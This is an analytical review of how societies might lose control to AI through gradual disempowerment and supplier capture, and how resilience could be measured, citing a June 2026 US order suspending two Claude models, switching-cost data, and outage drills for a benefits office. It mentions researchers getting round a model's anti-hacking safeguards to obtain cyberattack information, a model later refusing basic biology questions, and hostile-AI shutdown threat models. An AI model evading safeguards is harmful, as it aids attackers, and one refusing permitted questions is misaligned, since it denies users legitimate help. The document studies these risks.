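*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that slow capture could become permanent. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part in them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to give them some of what they want. In the paper's scenario, AI becomes a better or cheaper alternative to people in almost every role. Employers and ministries switch to AI for their own ordinary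 reasons, without anyone having to plan the outcome. As institutions need people less, people have less power to influence them. States may also use AI to influence what people believe, which makes organised resistance harder.

If this is right, the need for human participation is a slow variable. Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because an obedient system can still replace the workers whose cooperation the owner used to need. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

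*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that capture might begin before AI agents compete with people directly, when people who work with AI assistants compete with people who work without them. If the assisted teams win because they are faster, but their output reflects the assistant's values more than their own, important work will drift away from what people want while people are still doing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. In one of them, AI systems come to run society unchallenged. Real institutions face strikes, lawsuits and elections, and Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT with one order. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that such resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, so its success so far is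 weak evidence that it will work later.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test of the premise, because they need their citizens' taxes less. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over many decades, found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Pensioners are another awkward case for the argument. Economies can run without their labour, yet democracies treat them rather well because they vote. The disagreement is therefore about whether rights such as the vote would outlast the bargaining power that helped people win them.

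### Who sets the goals

A captured hospital may treat its patients promptly even though the society has lost control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Capture takes away the society's ability to set or change the hospital's goals. Uptime and recovery curves don't show this loss because they measure only whether a system achieves its goals.

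Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough variety of response, and parts whose aims agree with the whole. The third comes from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety (1956) holds that a controller needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, each kind of disturbance needs its own response. With *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* responses,

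$$\text{share of kinds the controller can put right} \le \frac{R}{D}$$

Suppose a court faces 12 kinds of forged evidence and its staff know 12 checks, one for each. AI tools then raise the number of kinds to 24, while the court, trusting its own AI, cuts staff until those who remain can perform only six of the checks. The court can now check for at most a quarter of the kinds of forgery it faces, whereas either change alone would have left it able to check for half.

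According to Chin and colleagues, AI can reduce the variety of responses available to people, as when they lose skills or organisations dismiss staff. It can also increase the variety of disturbances, as when it swamps courts with fake evidence or journals with fake papers. People can therefore lose control even if no AI gains it.

Some theorists reply that nobody ever controlled anything as messy as politics. Chin and colleagues quote one such view, that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system. They answer that someone who can observe a system and reliably steer it controls it in the sense that matters. This definition is hard to turn into a measurement. For example, one check may catch five kinds of forgery, but that number depends on who lists the kinds. Chin and colleagues also deliberately leave "reliably" to be defined case by case.

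### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. It gave a much smaller group access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards against hacking. It called the method narrow and said the capabilities it exposed were widely available in other models.

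The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The government let selected government organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards. Access for everyone else returned on 1 July.

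*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the case as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warns that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were especially exposed. Even switching to Opus 4.8, from the same supplier, could require them to check customer commitments, data rules and industry regulations first.

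Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) ran the next day under the words "wake-up call". Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that by 14 June the European Commission was insisting that the controls should not be discriminatory. The Commission could object, but the United States controlled access to the models.

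American commentators disagreed about who was to blame. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus replied that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

When Fable came back, some users complained that it was worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable refused basic biology questions and passed some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8. It also traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable to get information on how to carry out a cyberattack.

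The episode shows that one government could remove a leading model from every country within hours, and that foreign users had no say. It does not show that the United States had captured anyone, because Fable had been public for only three days, too short a time to build anything essential on it, and customers had other models to turn to. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

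Using such a switch may also weaken it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that countries that see the United States restrict its best models will build their own or find less restrictive partners, in which case the next order will reach fewer people. But if they find this too expensive and keep buying American models, they will remain as dependent on them as before, despite their complaints in June.

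### How easily customers can leave

A society can refuse a supplier only if it can replace it. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses American credit and debit card records up to April 2026 to study how consumers replace AI suppliers. In these records, 2.9% of consumers were paying for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and nearly all of them paid $30 a month or less. Each company kept only 20% to 45% of its paying customers for a year, which would mean losing 6% to 13% a month if customers left at a steady rate. Switching rose around major model releases, and fewer people paid for several services at once as the models grew more capable.

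*Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) compares this with business software, where the median company keeps 91% of its yearly revenue from existing customers. Lisa cautions that the two are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), argues that easy switching has forced AI companies to pass their gains on to users, which suggests that these users are not captive. Many companies still charge the $20 a month that OpenAI set three years earlier, for a much better product.

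The finding does not extend to hospitals or ministries. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the card records leave out free users and business contracts, and cannot show what it costs an organisation to retrain staff or repeat its security checks. Someone who cancels may also have moved to a free service rather than to a rival.

A simple formula shows how much those costs matter. Let *S* be the cost of moving to an equally good rival and *T* the number of years the customer plans ahead. The customer has no financial reason to leave while the supplier's extra yearly charge *m* satisfies

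$$m \le \frac{S}{T}$$

If someone would pay $24 to avoid the trouble of switching chatbots and plans a year ahead, the supplier can charge them up to $2 a month more than its rival. If moving costs a hospital group $3 million and it plans five years ahead, the supplier can charge it up to $600,000 a year more. Such costs seem to be rising in American business generally. Research by Azinovic-Yang, Kepler and colleagues, described in ProMarket, found that companies have come to expect longer customer relationships over the last two decades, mostly because leaving has become more expensive.

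Switching costs can also affect what customers pay. In 1993 American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free telephone numbers when they changed phone company. Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then cut their toll-free prices, so the difficulty of switching had kept them high. There is less evidence on AI and market power. *Competition in the age of AI* (OECD, 2026) found that firms that adopted non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power, but that sales tend to be more concentrated where AI innovation is.

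A supplier with captive customers can demand more than a higher price, and in a dispute the time needed to replace it may matter more. An office that can survive ten hours without AI might need six months to choose, test and install a new system. If the old supplier keeps serving it meanwhile, the move is only a nuisance. If the supplier cuts it off, the office fails on the first day. The office can safely refuse a supplier's demands only if its fallback lasts as long as the replacement takes. An organisation can measure both times by moving one function to a rival supplier as a drill, then check whether its fallback lasts long enough.

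Egan and colleagues also found that consumers care much less about which company supplies their AI than about having AI at all. That weakens each supplier, but it would not help a society that wanted to do without AI.

### Who can switch it off, and who can object

An essential function is exposed to capture if one actor can stop it and the people who rely on it have no other way to perform it. This suggests counting how many essential functions each company or government could stop without leaving a fallback. A European hospital's fallbacks, for example, would protect it from different threats.

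| Fallback | Works if the supplier withdraws service | Works if the US bans one model, as in June | Works if the US bans all American AI services abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same supplier | No | Yes | No |
| A model from an American rival | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model on the hospital's own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it needs replacement parts |
| Staff who can do the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

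Menlo Ventures' estimates imply about 3.5 effective suppliers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which together receive 88% of business spending, are all under US jurisdiction. If a foreign buyer divided its spending in the same way, the effective number of governments that could cut it off would be at most 1.3.

Some of these switches are necessary. A government that could not stop a dangerous model would be failing at its job, and Anthropic itself, in its statement, supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law. It also matters whether anyone can challenge the decision, and how fast. Negotiation ended the June order in less than three weeks, but an earlier dispute took far longer. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.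 Anthropic went to court, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, more than six months later, The Next Web reported in October 2026. An appeal that takes that long does little to protect a function that can survive only ten hours of interruption.

The Pentagon case also suggests that Anthropic had not captured the US government in early 2026. President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, and a government that can permanently drop a supplier can still say no to it. It is unclear from the order how much work the agencies lost.

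### Surviving a deliberate shutdown

A government facing a dangerous or captured AI system may have to switch off far more than one model. Gruetzemacher divides the possible measures into three classes. The mildest stay within a single data centre. The next might shut down cloud regions or parts of the internet, and the most extreme would cut power and industrial production, harming billions of people. Leaders will hesitate to give such orders unless they believe the country can survive them, so Gruetzemacher treats reserves of food, medicine and electricity as indirect protection against AI.

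A simple calculation makes the point. Suppose a shutdown costs *C*, and prevents a loss of *L* if the danger is real, which has probability *p*. Ordering it is worthwhile on average if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a shutdown would cost $200 billion and the disaster it would prevent would cost $1 trillion, leaders should wait until they are more than 20% sure that the disaster will otherwise happen. If fallbacks cut the cost of the shutdown to $50 billion, 5% is enough, so leaders can act earlier. The cost of a shutdown also sets the upper limit on what a captor can demand, because a society that would lose $200 billion by refusing will accept almost any demand that costs less.

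Gruetzemacher writes that the ability to shut down a hostile AI system could deter it by making it less certain of winning. Deterrence does not help against slow capture, because nobody intends it. For accidental losses of control, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. These respond to sudden events, so a dependence that deepens by 2% a year would never trip one.

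If shutdowns cause little disruption, leaders will also order them on weaker grounds. The June order disrupted the United States little because Opus 4.8 kept running, and Anthropic argues that the evidence behind the order would not have justified a recall. A faction that seized a national shutdown system could use it to shut down everyone else's AI, so it matters more who can order a shutdown as shutdowns become less disruptive.

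### What political scientists already measure

In 2000, Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann of the World Bank published one of the first attempts to measure the capture of governments, based on a survey of firms in 22 formerly communist countries. They asked firms how much the private purchase of laws, decrees and court rulings affected their business. In the worst-affected countries, firms that bought influence did better than their competitors, while business as a whole did worse. But Belarus and Uzbekistan, both dictatorships, had low scores, probably because firms there had little chance of buying a state that controlled them. The survey measured capture by firms, so a country captured by its ruler could still score low.

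The closest equivalent for capture by a faction is V-Dem, a project based in Gothenburg that asks several thousand experts to rate countries' elections, courts and freedoms. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese and colleagues, 2021) used V-Dem data and found that only about one in five democracies that began a sustained decline avoided breaking down. Democracies with courts able to restrain the government were more likely both to avoid decline and to survive it. This is the best evidence that any candidate criterion for capture predicts an outcome. It supports asking whether decisions can be appealed, but there is no set score at which courts count as strong enough.

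Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that measures more objective than expert ratings, such as how often governments lose elections, show little sign of a recent worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that the experts may have become gloomier. Capture is also less permanent than the picture of a deep hollow suggests. Nord and colleagues found that about half of all declines in democracy since 1900 later reversed. Many of these countries recovered only after democracy had broken down, so a decline can lead to breakdown and still be reversed later.

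Resilience theory explains why a captured state is harder to leave than to avoid, but it can't predict how hard leaving would be. The usable measures come from competition economics, which can estimate the cost of replacing a supplier, and from political science, which can rate the courts. Neither field yet has records of who controls the AI that a country's essential services use. Governments could start by asking each of those services how long it would take to replace its AI supplier, how long it could run without one, and who could order it to stop.

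## Indices, service standards and stress tests

If a government asked every essential service how long it could run without its AI, it would need a way to check thousands of answers. For other hazards, governments score a country with an index, limit how long a service may be down, or run exercises in which they deliberately make something fail. Researchers and regulators have begun to apply all three methods to AI.

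### Scoring a whole country

Disaster planners have built dozens of indices of how well places would cope with floods and hurricanes. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI and sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on online services. Coping capacity covers what a country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers slower measures, such as training security specialists or setting safety standards.

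A trial of the framework used public data on Australia to assess the risk that people would use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological attacks. The results were hard to interpret. The UN's telecommunications agency had put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had suffered a cyberattack, compared with an average of about 20% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The higher rate might reflect weak defences, or Australian firms might be better at noticing attacks.

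Gandhi and colleagues could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough because they had not defined an ideal level and had no comparable data from other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only whether a country does better than others, so a badly prepared country could still come first.

They also gave Australia no overall score. An index usually adds up its indicators with weights,

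$$I = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the score on indicator *i* and the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1. Suppose country A scores 90 for emergency staff and 30 for how quickly it fixes security flaws, while country B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. With a weight of 0.7 on fixing flaws, B leads by 57 to 48. Serious AI disasters have been too rare to show which weights are right. A total can also hide a fatal gap, because no number of hospital beds will pay benefits when the payment system is down.

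The framework does not yet measure AI dependence, though Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding over-reliance on AI and loss of skill later. Their notes on Australia mention Facebook's eight-day block on news there in February 2021, which disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. Facebook was fighting a bill that would have made it pay publishers, and it restored the news after the government agreed to amendments. None of the indicators in the trial would have shown how exposed Australia was to that kind of pressure.

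### Whether indices predict recovery

The evidence from natural disasters is mixed. In 2017 Laura Bakkensen and colleagues tested five well-known American indices of resilience and vulnerability against disasters in the south-eastern United States. Four of the five explained differences in damage as their designers would have expected, three explained deaths, and only two explained how often the government declared a disaster.

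Many of Australia's scores for biological risk came from the Global Health Security Index. Its first edition, in October 2019, ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, but both then had more COVID-19 deaths per head than many countries ranked far below them. A 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, after adjusting for the age of each population and for deaths that countries had failed to count. The index therefore seems to be somewhat informative about countries in general, but anyone who had relied on the rank of one particular country could have been badly wrong.

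Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, extended the framework of Gandhi and colleagues to companies that deploy AI agents. They wrote 16 indicators, such as whether someone can halt an agent quickly and whether the company reports incidents publicly. They searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence of each indicator using 306 keywords, read every match and kept 142 passages. Coverage was best where safety also helps to sell products, as with tools against hackers and verified identities for agents, and thinner on commitments that could cost the company money, such as a duty to shut agents down in an emergency or to repair the harm they cause.

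Simons and colleagues measured only what Microsoft chose to publish, so a company could raise its score by publishing more. They propose using incident databases to check whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents, but nobody has done this yet.

Both teams build on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). It argues that governments cannot rely only on controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them, because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so society also has to adapt. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly, defence stops that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the harm that follows. An office that pays benefits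 might keep AI out of the most urgent decisions (avoidance), have people check a sample of its answers (defence), and make emergency payments to claimants it has wrongly refused (remedy).

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. This is closer to how fast a society learns than to how large a shock it can absorb. One could measure it as the time between the discovery of a risk and a working response, which for smoking was decades.

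Researchers have barely begun to measure whether responses to harms from AI work. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Simons and colleagues, progress is slow partly because the benefits of resilience spread so widely that no single organisation has much incentive to pay for it. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but there is little concrete evidence on how well most measures would work against harms from AI.

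### How long a service may fail

British financial regulators focus on individual services rather than whole countries. They require banks and other large financial firms to list their important business services, such as cash withdrawals. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable, usually stated as a length of time. The firm must then map the people, technology and suppliers that the service needs, and show that it could stay within the limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. These rules have applied in full since 2025 (Shelby 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*).

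The mapping matters because a service can fail because of something nobody thought of as part of it. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

An impact tolerance specifies "resilience of what to what" better than any index does. But each firm usually sets its own, which gives it a reason to pick one it can already meet. The Bank of England has set a common limit for the most important payments, which should go through by the end of the day they are due.

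The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. Firms must also plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function, and this requirement is the part of the law most relevant to capture.

One bank can do little about a fault at a supplier that most banks share, so regulators have started to supervise some suppliers directly. Britain's rules for critical suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury named it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains. In July 2026 the Treasury named the first four, the cloud computing businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and other regulators have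 overseen them since 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Tech Monitor reports that the four must run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly. In the EU, regulators have named 19 firms under DORA, including IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

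Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the first list in either place. Amazon resells Claude, so supervision of Amazon's cloud may cover some use of it, but it does not cover a bank's direct contract with Anthropic. Either company may be added later to the British list, which Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes as a rolling programme. The banks' own duties already apply. Under both sets of rules, an AI system that supports an important service is subject to the same tests as any other technology.

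Shelby argues that firms often don't treat AI as a resilience issue. Their AI committees check whether a model is fair, accurate and well documented, while a separate team handles resilience and may never hear of the model. A bank could satisfy every rule about trustworthy AI and still have a vital service that stops when one supplier fails. Shelby suggests sorting each use of AI by how important it is and how easily the firm could replace it. The firm might switch to another model, fall back on people or simpler software, or have no alternative. A bank that replaced its old fraud-detection rules with an AI model and then deleted the rules would have no alternative, possibly without anyone having decided to accept the risk.

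### When the service runs but the answers are wrong

Engineers who run large computer systems call it a grey failure when a component keeps running but does not work properly. Shelby argues that AI normally fails this way. In one of Shelby's examples, a lender uses a model to score loan applications and then starts to serve a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, but its scores become steadily less accurate. Because the service never goes down, the lender never breaches a tolerance stated in hours of downtime.

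Shelby therefore proposes that tolerances should also limit how wrong a service may be, and that firms should decide beforehand how bad a model must get before they treat it as failed. Regulators have some experience with this kind of problem, since the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test asked firms how they would cope if an attack had corrupted retail payments data. AI makes the problem harder because a supplier can change a rented model without notice, and the customer cannot look inside it.

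### A benefits office without its AI

A simplified example of a benefits office shows how a tolerance for disruption leads to a staffing level. Each day, 20,000 claims arrive and 1,000 staff use AI to decide them, at 20 claims each. Without AI, only half the staff can decide claims, at 10 a day each, so the office decides 5,000 a day. During an outage, the backlog grows by 15,000 claims a day, reaching 45,000 after three days. When the AI returns, staff work overtime and decide 24,000 claims a day. Because 20,000 new claims still arrive daily, the backlog shrinks by only 4,000 a day and takes 11.25 days to clear, so the three-day outage disrupts the office for about two weeks in total.

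The time to clear the queue does not show how long anyone waits for money. If staff take claims in order of arrival, the longest extra wait is

$$W = T\left(1 - \frac{m}{a}\right)$$

where *T* is the length of the outage in days, *m* is the number of claims that staff can decide by hand each day, and *a* is the number that arrive. Here it is 3 × (1 − 5,000/20,000) = 2.25 days. It falls on the person whose claim staff reach just as the AI returns. Overtime after the outage shortens the queue but cannot shorten that person's wait, so only work by hand during the outage can bring the maximum down.

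Suppose ministers decide that nobody should wait more than two extra days, because many claimants have no savings, and that the office should plan for an outage of three days. Rearranging the formula gives

$$m \ge a\left(1 - \frac{W}{T}\right) = 20{,}000 \times \left(1 - \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 6{,}667$$

claims a day by hand, which takes 667 skilled people. The table shows what other limits would require for the same outage.

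| Longest extra wait | Claims decided by hand each day | Skilled staff at work | Days to clear the queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 days (as now) | 5,000 | 500 | 11.25 |
| 2 days | 6,667 | 667 | 10 |
| 1.5 days | 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 day | 13,333 | 1,333 | 5 |

Meeting a one-day limit would take more skilled people than the office employs. Even the two-day limit requires some spare staff. If 15% of staff are away on a typical day, the office must employ about 785 skilled people to have 667 at work.

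Ministers might prefer a cheaper way to protect the people who need money soonest. If a quarter of claims are urgent, the present 500 skilled staff can decide all of those on the day they arrive and leave the rest for later, provided somebody can identify the urgent claims without AI. The office could also pay first and check later. Britain's welfare ministry did something similar in the second half of March 2020, when about 950,000 people claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, instead of the usual 100,000 or so. It moved thousands of staff from other work and relaxed some checks. Most people got their money, but overpayments through fraud and error rose from 9.4% of spending to 14.5% the following year, partly because of the relaxed checks.

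Skilled staff cannot make up for every loss of AI. If the supplier withdrew its AI for good and a replacement took six months, the office would have to decide all 20,000 claims a day by hand. That would take 2,000 skilled people, twice its entire staff. To protect against that kind of loss, the office needs a second system that it has already tested.

The two-day limit also doesn't help if the AI keeps running but starts to get more claims wrong. Suppose 2% of decisions are normally wrong, and an update from the supplier doubles that to 4%. Another 400 people a day get a wrong decision, but nobody waits any longer. If the office finds out after 30 days, it has to find 12,000 extra mistakes among 600,000 decisions. Rechecking every decision by hand at 5,000 a day would take 120 days, even if the staff did nothing else.

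A daily check would catch the problem much sooner. Each day, staff decide 500 randomly chosen claims without seeing the AI's answers, and the office compares the two sets of decisions. It should find about 10 AI mistakes a day when the error rate is 2%, and about 20 when it is 4%. If the office investigates whenever it finds 18 or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 75 days and a more than 90% chance of noticing a doubling from 2% to 4% within two days. The check takes 50 people a day and lowers the office's output by 2.5%. It also gives each of 667 skilled staff a day's practice roughly every 13 working days. It cannot find mistakes that the staff would make too.

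### Switching the AI off on purpose

The office may wrongly believe that 667 people can work by hand. Shelby warns that firms often name human oversight as their safeguard after letting the human process decline, and calls such a fallback fictional.

To find out, the office could choose 100 of its 1,000 staff at random and switch off their AI for three days without warning. The whole staff would have to decide 6,667 claims a day to meet the tolerance, so these 100 people would have to decide 667. At present they would manage about 500. The random choice of staff can shift the result by about 90 in either direction, so the office should aim for somewhat more than 667 or repeat the test. The other 900 people, working overtime at 24 claims each, would decide 21,600 claims a day, so the test need not make any claimant wait longer.

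Switching off the AI in the whole office for half a day would reveal problems that appear when everyone changes over at once, such as too few forms or a jammed advice line. Testing a tenth of the staff would miss these problems. The half-day test would leave a queue of 7,500 claims, which overtime could clear in two days.

There seems to be no published account of a public service switching off its AI to test whether its staff could cope. The closest examples are medical trials, such as those that gave doctors AI for colonoscopies only on some days or in some months. Other industries go further. For more than a decade, Netflix has run Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss.

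When criminals locked the computers of the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019, the company ran some plants by hand, and in some cases retired workers came back to show how. An organisation whose staff had only ever worked with AI would have no former workers who could teach the others to work without it.

One reason to begin testing early is that reliance on AI may become hard to undo. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study of AI in American critical infrastructure, expect AI to replace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They argue that measures to protect resilience have to come now, before changing course becomes too difficult. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.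 The stakes also differ between sectors. They note that a bank's faulty model might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a water utility could leave people without water.

*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how operators of industrial plants could lose practice at manual control. AI now mostly advises operators and helps them notice problems earlier. They may control the plant manually less often as AI starts to choose the normal settings and filter the alarms. Plants keep separate emergency shutdown equipment, but it can only stop a plant safely, not keep it running.

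Dependence on AI involves more than staff. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of the systems AI runs on, to make sure a failure in one part does not spread to the rest. For the benefits office, such a test might involve cutting power to one data centre and checking whether another takes over.

Exercises can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test of how it would cope with a loss of power, because of a flawed design and the operators' mistakes. Where a mistake could kill people, it is better to start with a simulator. A benefits office can safely run some exercises that a chemical plant should not.

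### Comparing the three methods

| Method | Can it be measured in advance? | Is there a level that counts as enough? | Has it predicted anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Yes, mostly from public data | No | Sometimes, for natural disasters and pandemics |
| Service standard | Yes, if someone tests the service | Yes, once a firm or government sets it | Not shown |
| Switching AI off | Yes, directly | Only if a standard supplies one | Untested for long outages |

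A service standard backed by exercises comes closest to a measurable criterion for resilience. The standard sets a required level of service, which indices do not, and people outside the office can understand and debate it. The exercises show whether the office can reach that level. An index is more useful for deciding where to look first. For instance, it can show that a country has no data on how its hospitals would work without AI.

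Nobody has yet shown that firms with tested tolerances do better in real outages. Some of the data for such a study exists in Britain, where nine large banks and building societies told Parliament's Treasury Committee that they had more than 800 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025. Researchers with access to their test results could check whether the firms that tested most had shorter or less harmful outages. The study would cover only outages lasting hours or days.

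Cost will probably limit how many services adopt the method. The benefits office has to train at least 167 more people in work they will seldom do, and a finance ministry may see that as waste. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that AI accidents will be a normal part of life and that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge for a country. Jackson bases that conclusion on scenarios, not observed cases.

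A standard for each service can also miss a weakness in the country as a whole. The benefits office might plan to borrow 167 skilled people from the tax office, while the tax office plans to borrow from the benefits office. Each plan would pass its own test, but both would fail if the same model went down in both offices. A government could find the conflict by comparing the plans, or by switching off the AI in both offices on the same day.

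## Critiques of resilience as a policy goal

A government that limits how long people may wait for benefits during an outage has decided that resilience is worth paying for, but many social scientists are less sure. They argue that the term has too many meanings to guide policy, and that it encourages governments to stop preventing harm and ask everyone else to cope with it.

### Ten meanings of one word

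In 2007 Fridolin Brand and Kurt Jax counted at least ten approaches to resilience among researchers. Their article, reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, criticises a paper that included leadership, foreign aid, cultural diversity and the end of civil unrest among the components of a resilient coast. A concept this broad excludes almost nothing. Brand and Jax wanted a scientific concept that lets people name what they are assessing, decide whether it is resilient, and judge how resilient it is. They also objected that broad versions mix facts with values. Peace is desirable, so counting it towards a resilience score is partly a judgement about how people should live. They thought researchers should state such judgements openly and defend them.

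Brand and Jax wanted to keep the loose meaning of resilience as a boundary object, the sociologists' term for an idea that different groups can share while each understands it in its own way. The loose meaning helps ecologists, engineers and officials start working together, while a strict version is used for measurement. This works as long as people notice which version they are using. A minister thinking of lost jobs and an engineer thinking of spare servers can both vote to set up a committee on AI resilience, then discover that they disagree only when somebody asks whether the committee has succeeded.

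Holling and his colleagues later proposed that ecosystems and societies pass through an adaptive cycle of four phases. In a forest, fast-growing plants colonise open ground (growth), old trees gradually lock up the nutrients (conservation), a fire or an insect outbreak frees them (release), and new species compete for the space (reorganisation). Holling described each phase by the system's potential, connectedness and resilience, but researchers have never agreed on units for any of the three.

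Because the adaptive cycle's three quantities have no units, almost any history fits it. The AI industry of 2026 could be in the conservation phase, because three companies take most of the business spending, or in the growth phase, because products improve quickly and consumers switch easily. Someone who predicts a collapse can choose the first reading, then switch to the second if no collapse comes. David Angeler and colleagues looked for the cycle in records of Baltic Sea plankton in 2015, and in 2020 Wolfgang zu Castell and Hannah Schrenk proposed calculating the three quantities from the flow of information between a system's parts. Neither method has become standard. The cycle may still prompt useful questions, such as what a long period of success has made rigid, but it is not a measurable criterion.

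### Choosing what has to survive

Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) argue in *Why resilience is unappealing to social science* that social scientists resist resilience theory because of its basic ideas, including system boundaries, equilibrium, self-organisation and function. Better definitions would therefore not satisfy every critic. A labour market's boundaries are harder to identify than a lake's, and police officers and the people they arrest may disagree about what a police force is for. For these reasons, Olsson and colleagues oppose bringing social science under one theory of resilience and prefer to use several approaches side by side, including social science's own concepts.

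In *Is resilience a normative concept?*, Thorén and Olsson (2017) formalise resilience as the ability of a system *S* to absorb a disturbance *D* while keeping a property *I*. This definition is purely descriptive. A tennis ball, for example, keeps its shell unbroken under a squeeze that would crush an egg. In their account, values enter with the choice of *I*, which is the difficult step for a society. If storms drive a coastal village to move inland, the same move counts as collapse if the village's location was essential to it, and as successful adaptation if what mattered was that the neighbours stayed together.

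Suppose a court uses AI to prepare 400 cases a day, each with a hearing. When the AI fails, the judges hold 40 hearings and decide the other 360 cases on the papers alone. If the performance measure *I* is the number of cases decided, the court has lost no function, but if it is the share of people wanting a hearing who get one, the court has lost 90%. A recovery curve would be flat under the first measure and show a deep drop under the second, and more data would not settle which measure to use.

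Researchers can also choose *I* without noticing. Thorén and Olsson describe an analysis of recovery from Hurricane Katrina that found data for 98 of 130 candidate variables. By these variables, a resilient city's residents are young, healthy, well-educated English speakers who own a car and a house, so a city could raise its score by driving out its poorer residents.

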